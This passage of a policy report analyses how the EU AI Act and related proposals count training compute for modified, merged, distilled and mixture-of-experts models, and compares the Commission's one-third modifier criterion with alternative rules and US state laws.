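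Williams and colleagues therefore sketch a test for when downstream duties may be justified. The original model must already be regulated, and the downstream developer must have knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or have another reason to think the modification could create an unacceptable risk. The developer would then have to register and show either that it had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that it had taken effective measures against it.

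Compute plays a minor part in this test. Heavy use would be one possible sign of unacceptable risk, and they suggest an initial level of perhaps 10% of the threshold for upstream developers, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU. The second company in the example used twice that amount, but its base model was below 10^25 FLOP and so was not regulated as a model with systemic risk. If the test is applied under the systemic-risk rules, the company would have no duties, however much compute it used.

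Pistillo and Villalobos found the same gap in SB 1047. Williams and colleagues leave it open deliberately, because they want downstream duties to reinforce the existing rules without extending them to more models. They accept that a less advanced model could, in theory, become unacceptably risky after large enhancements. Their approach seems right for cases where someone removes the safeguards from a powerful model, but it does little about a developer who builds a powerful model in stages.

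In the March 2025 version of the paper, Williams and colleagues also suggest using compute to regulate upstream developers. A developer might have to block fine-tuning that uses more than a set share, such as 10%, of the compute originally used to train the model, or else make additional checks. For the base model in the example, a 10% limit would be 9×10^23 FLOP. The developer could enforce the limit on its own servers, but not on copies that people had downloaded.

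The researchers acknowledge that a compute criterion has weaknesses. Compute is fairly easy to measure, and a compute threshold tends to select companies with more resources, but any particular threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer can stop just short of it. A threshold also misses small amounts of fine-tuning that remove a model's safeguards. The researchers compare the problem to aviation, where regulators treat minor and major changes to an aircraft differently and may require a new certificate after an extensive redesign. The European Commission later set its threshold for modified AI models at a third of the original model's training compute.

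## Counting by default and the EU's rule for modified models, from mid-2025

When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI, so ignoring the rest made little difference to the total. Reasoning models changed that, because developers give them extra post-training, usually with reinforcement learning, so that they work through a problem at length before answering.

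Erben and colleagues illustrate the change with two models. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5×10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the 3.8×10^25 used in pre-training. For DeepSeek's R1, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of total compute. The contrast may be exaggerated, because the Llama figure omits every other kind of post-training and relies on a guess about how many examples Meta used in each training step. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, a related DeepSeek model, used a fifth as much compute as pre-training, or about 17% of the two stages combined.

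The extra compute led to large gains. During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71%. OpenAI's o1, which Epoch AI guesses was built on GPT-4o, scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Its reasoning training probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Some of the gain came from letting o1 spend longer on each answer.

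These results support the warning about raw sums of compute in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, which Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff. The paper estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, reasoning training that used 10% as much compute as pre-training would catch up within about half a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as developers obtained more chips.

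The essay also criticises thresholds for missing compute that developers use outside the main training stages. They use it for teacher models, synthetic data and reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training budget. Epoch AI still thinks compute can help regulators decide which models deserve scrutiny.

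### Three rules for an inclusive count

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, published the report by Erben, Negele, Heim and Sevilla in October 2025. According to a note in the report, an author need not agree with every claim, so Heim's authorship does not prove that he had given up the pre-training rule. The report's recommendations are not Commission policy.

Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can predict which training techniques will matter, so a regulator should include computation by default and require a reason to exclude it. Under their proposal, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

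AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, shows why Erben and colleagues ask about inputs. It used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train on the result, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute. They include the search because the positions it produced were useful mainly to that version of the system.

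They leave out abandoned experiments and the preparation of reusable datasets. Unlike Casper and colleagues, they would count training meant to make a model safer, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes the model more capable. In the example model, both companies updated the final parameters, so the total is 1.1×10^25 FLOP.

Developers would average the operation-counting and hardware estimates of this total. The body of the report uses the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates' product. The annex uses the harmonic mean, which is lower whenever the estimates differ. The two means differ by only 1.4% when one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the average gap in the report's sample, and by 6% when one is twice the other.

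Whether the estimates are averaged at all can matter more than which mean is used. Suppose operation counting gives 1.1×10^25 FLOP for the example model and the hardware method gives 7.9×10^24. The geometric mean is 9.3×10^24 and the harmonic mean is 9.2×10^24, both below the EU's threshold. The second company would struggle to produce a hardware estimate for the whole model, since the first company has the logs for the base model.

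The remaining rule exempts operations from detailed tracking if together they use less than 20% of the total compute, unless the regulator asks for details. The second company's training is 18% of the example model's total, but the rule doesn't make clear whether exempt compute still counts toward the total. If it does, the company can report a rough figure and the total stays at 1.1×10^25. If it doesn't, the total falls to 9×10^24, which puts the model under the threshold.

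Erben and colleagues write of exempting techniques from "detailed tracking requirements", which suggests that the compute still counts. But they also write that a regulator can ask for a technique to be "explicitly counted", which suggests that it is otherwise left out. It is safer to read the exemption as covering only record-keeping, because leaving out up to 20% of the compute would let a model reach 1.25×10^25 FLOP before it crossed the EU's threshold. It could also exclude most or all of R1's post-training, the kind of compute that prompted the inclusive rule.

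The 20% figure comes from the roughly 18% disagreement that remains between the two estimates after averaging. That disagreement is a reason not to demand precise records of small items, but a weaker reason to omit them, because measurement errors can raise or lower the total, while omissions always lower it.

### Merged, combined and distilled models

For merged models, Erben and colleagues count a shared base model once and add the training unique to each version. Suppose two companies each train a copy of the 9×10^24 FLOP base model with another 2×10^24 FLOP, and someone merges the two versions by averaging their parameters. The merged model's total is 1.3×10^25 FLOP. Adding the two versions' full totals would count the base model twice and give 2.2×10^25 FLOP.

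Erben and colleagues count compute differently for a mixture of experts, a model that contains several component networks and uses only some of them for each token. If a developer builds one from existing models, they count only the compute of the largest, so a combination of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each counts as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They reason that the combination brings together existing capabilities without necessarily creating new ones. They concede that a developer could hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but they have seen no evidence of this.

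These treatments are not very consistent. If two models are trained independently with 6×10^24 FLOP each, merging them gives a count of 1.2×10^25 FLOP, and so does joining them before release if one is a text model and the other an image model. Using them as parts of a mixture of experts gives 6×10^24. The final parameters come from both training runs in every case, so the default rule would add the compute of both. Erben and colleagues take the maximum for a mixture of experts but add for merged models, even though they accept that adding exaggerates the capability gained from merging.

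They also apply the largest-only approach to "parameter initialisation", which means starting a new model from an old one's parameters, as the second company did in the example. There is only one earlier model, so the largest figure is its 9×10^24. The sensible course is then to add the new training compute to that figure, though the report does not say so explicitly.

For distillation, they count the student's training and the computation that a fixed teacher uses to produce its outputs, but exclude the teacher's own training. Producing the outputs can take more compute than training the student. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, and producing an output takes about two. If the teacher has ten times the student's parameters and processes all the same tokens, it adds 10 × 2/6, or about 3.3 times the student's training compute. A student trained with 2×10^24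 FLOP would have a total of about 8.7×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold even if the teacher took 2×10^25 FLOP to train.

Their test does not clearly support this result. They classify a teacher model's next-token probabilities as inputs tailored to the student's current state. But a fixed teacher working through a fixed dataset produces the same probabilities whatever the student has learned, so a developer could store them and reuse them for another student. The annex lists distillation among the problems that need further work.

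Synthetic data makes the inconsistency worse. Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate reusable text, so a student model trained on its teacher's text would count as 2×10^24 FLOP, while one trained on the same teacher's output probabilities would count as 8.7×10^24 FLOP.

Excluding synthetic data also conflicts with Recital 111, which lists it as something to count. Erben and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but object to counting synthetic data on practical grounds. An auditor often cannot tell which model wrote a text, and a developer may generate 100 answers and keep only one. They also don't want to treat a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it.

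### What the Commission counts

The European Commission issued its own counting rules in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. This was before the Joint Research Centre published the report but after its authors and other experts had given advice. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. Their treatment of specific cases differs from the report's in two important ways.

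| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training the models in a merger | Add, with a shared base counted once | Add |
| Training existing models that become a mixture of experts | Largest only | Add |
| Training a distillation teacher | Exclude | Exclude |
| Generating private synthetic data | Exclude | Include, with discarded samples |
| Generating public synthetic data | Exclude | Exclude |
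| Failed experiments | Exclude | Exclude |

The Commission's approach to combined models is more consistent, because it adds the compute used to train any existing parameters that a developer reuses. A combination of ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^26 FLOP. Its approach to synthetic data is also closer to Recital 111, though it excludes publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text.

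Synthetic data could determine the example model's status before anyone modifies it. If the first company had used an additional 25% on top of its 9×10^24 FLOP to generate private training data, the base model's cumulative compute would be 1.1×10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rules but still 9×10^24 under Erben and colleagues' rules.

The Commission lets developers use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. For a reported figure of 1.1×10^25, that allows a true value between 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25.

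### When a modifier becomes a provider

The AI Act places the duties on a model's provider, usually the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The compute count does not determine who has these duties. If the same provider keeps training a model after the large pre-training run, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds up all the compute. If one company had done all the training in the example, it would have a single model trained with 1.1×10^25 FLOP and would have to notify the Commission.

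A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the example, a third is 3×10^24 FLOP. The second company used 2×10^24 FLOP, 22% of the original model's training compute, so by this criterion it does not become a provider.

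The Commission chose a relative limit because modifying a large model takes more compute than modifying a small one with the same data. In the usual approximation, the number of parameters is the same for the original training and the modification, so it cancels, leaving:

modification share ≈ new tokens ÷ original tokens

For a conventional training run, the limit is therefore roughly a limit on the amount of training data. If a model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, a company modifying it could train it on up to 5 trillion more without becoming a provider. This approximation is less accurate for reinforcement learning, because generating the answers the model learns from also uses compute.

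A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original compute uses a fixed limit instead. If the base model already counts as having systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Otherwise it is 3.3×10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, the level at which the Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose. The second company used 60 times this lower limit, so it would become a provider if it could not estimate the base model's compute, but not if it knew the figure.

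An earlier draft of the rules would have covered the example model directly. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) proposed that a modifier add the original model's compute to its own if it knew, or should have known, that figure. If the total exceeded 10^25, the modifier would have had the duties for models with systemic risk. The reason was that nobody would otherwise have assessed those risks, since the original model was under the threshold. The final rules for modifiers omit this condition, although the reason for it still applies.

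Under the final guidelines, a modifier clearly takes on the systemic-risk duties if it passes the one-third limit and the base model already has systemic risk. The guidelines are less clear about a smaller base model, which the section on modifiers does not cover. If the second company had used 4×10^24 FLOP, it would have passed the limit and become a provider. The counting rules include the training behind reused parameters, so the total would be 1.3×10^25 FLOP and the systemic-risk duties would presumably apply.

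In the actual example, the same counting rules still give the modified model 1.1×10^25 FLOP, but the company that made it is not its provider. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for modifications below the limit. Orrick thinks this implies that the original provider remains responsible. That would be awkward here, because the original provider might not know that another company had taken its model over the threshold.

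In deciding who modified a model, the Commission may consider who controls its parameters, for instance when a customer fine-tunes it on the original provider's servers. If the first company therefore counted as the modifier, the compute would add up to 1.1×10^25 FLOP and the company would have to notify the Commission.

Companies could also stay under the one-third limit by training a model in stages. If three companies in turn each added 30% to the compute of the model they received, the total would rise from 9×10^24 to about 2×10^25. None would exceed the limit if each measured its added compute against that of the model it received. The guidelines do not specify whether this is the right comparison.

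The European Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, and its *General FAQ* describes cases where modifiers become providers as exceptional. The burden is deliberately low, and even modifiers that become providers need only document their own changes and data, unless the model has systemic risk.

### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

In another report for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose comparing the original and modified versions directly. An evaluator could compare their capabilities across different areas or their answers to individual questions. If their behaviour differed enough, the regulator could treat the modified version as a new model.

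Direct testing could identify modifications that use little compute but have large effects, such as the fine-tuning that produced Toolformer. It could also allow exemptions for modifications that use a lot of compute but make little difference. In the example, the evaluator would ignore the 22% figure and look at what the second company's training had changed.

Because such testing is slow and expensive, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider cheaper proxies, including the fine-tuning method and the amounts of compute and data. They recommend experiments to test how well these proxies predict changes in behaviour. The Commission's criterion is also a proxy, used to judge whether the model has changed significantly, but the guidelines cite no experiments showing that a third is the right limit.

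Pacchiardi and colleagues do not propose a limit of their own, which they regard as a matter of policy and law. They also do not try to determine when a modification creates systemic risk. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because a large change in behaviour can make a model safer. A developer might train one version of a model to be better at biological weapons and another to remove its knowledge of them. Both would behave differently from the original, but only the first would need closer oversight.

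### Thresholds and enforcement in 2026

Erben and colleagues also recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that regulators could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The example model would be far below that threshold under any of the counting rules. The EU's Digital Omnibus law amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the changes listed in the law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), do not include the compute threshold.

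In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office has published answers to companies' questions about modified models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, a company's duties may depend on its operational control over the resulting system as well as the extent of the modification. The office has mainly relied on technical discussions with companies, and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

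American state laws have moved in different directions on modified models. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning compute together with pre-training compute, so a company that used 9×10^25 FLOP for pre-training and then 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning would exceed the 10^26 threshold. In New York, distilling a model from a frontier model is no longer enough on its own to bring it under the RAISE Act.
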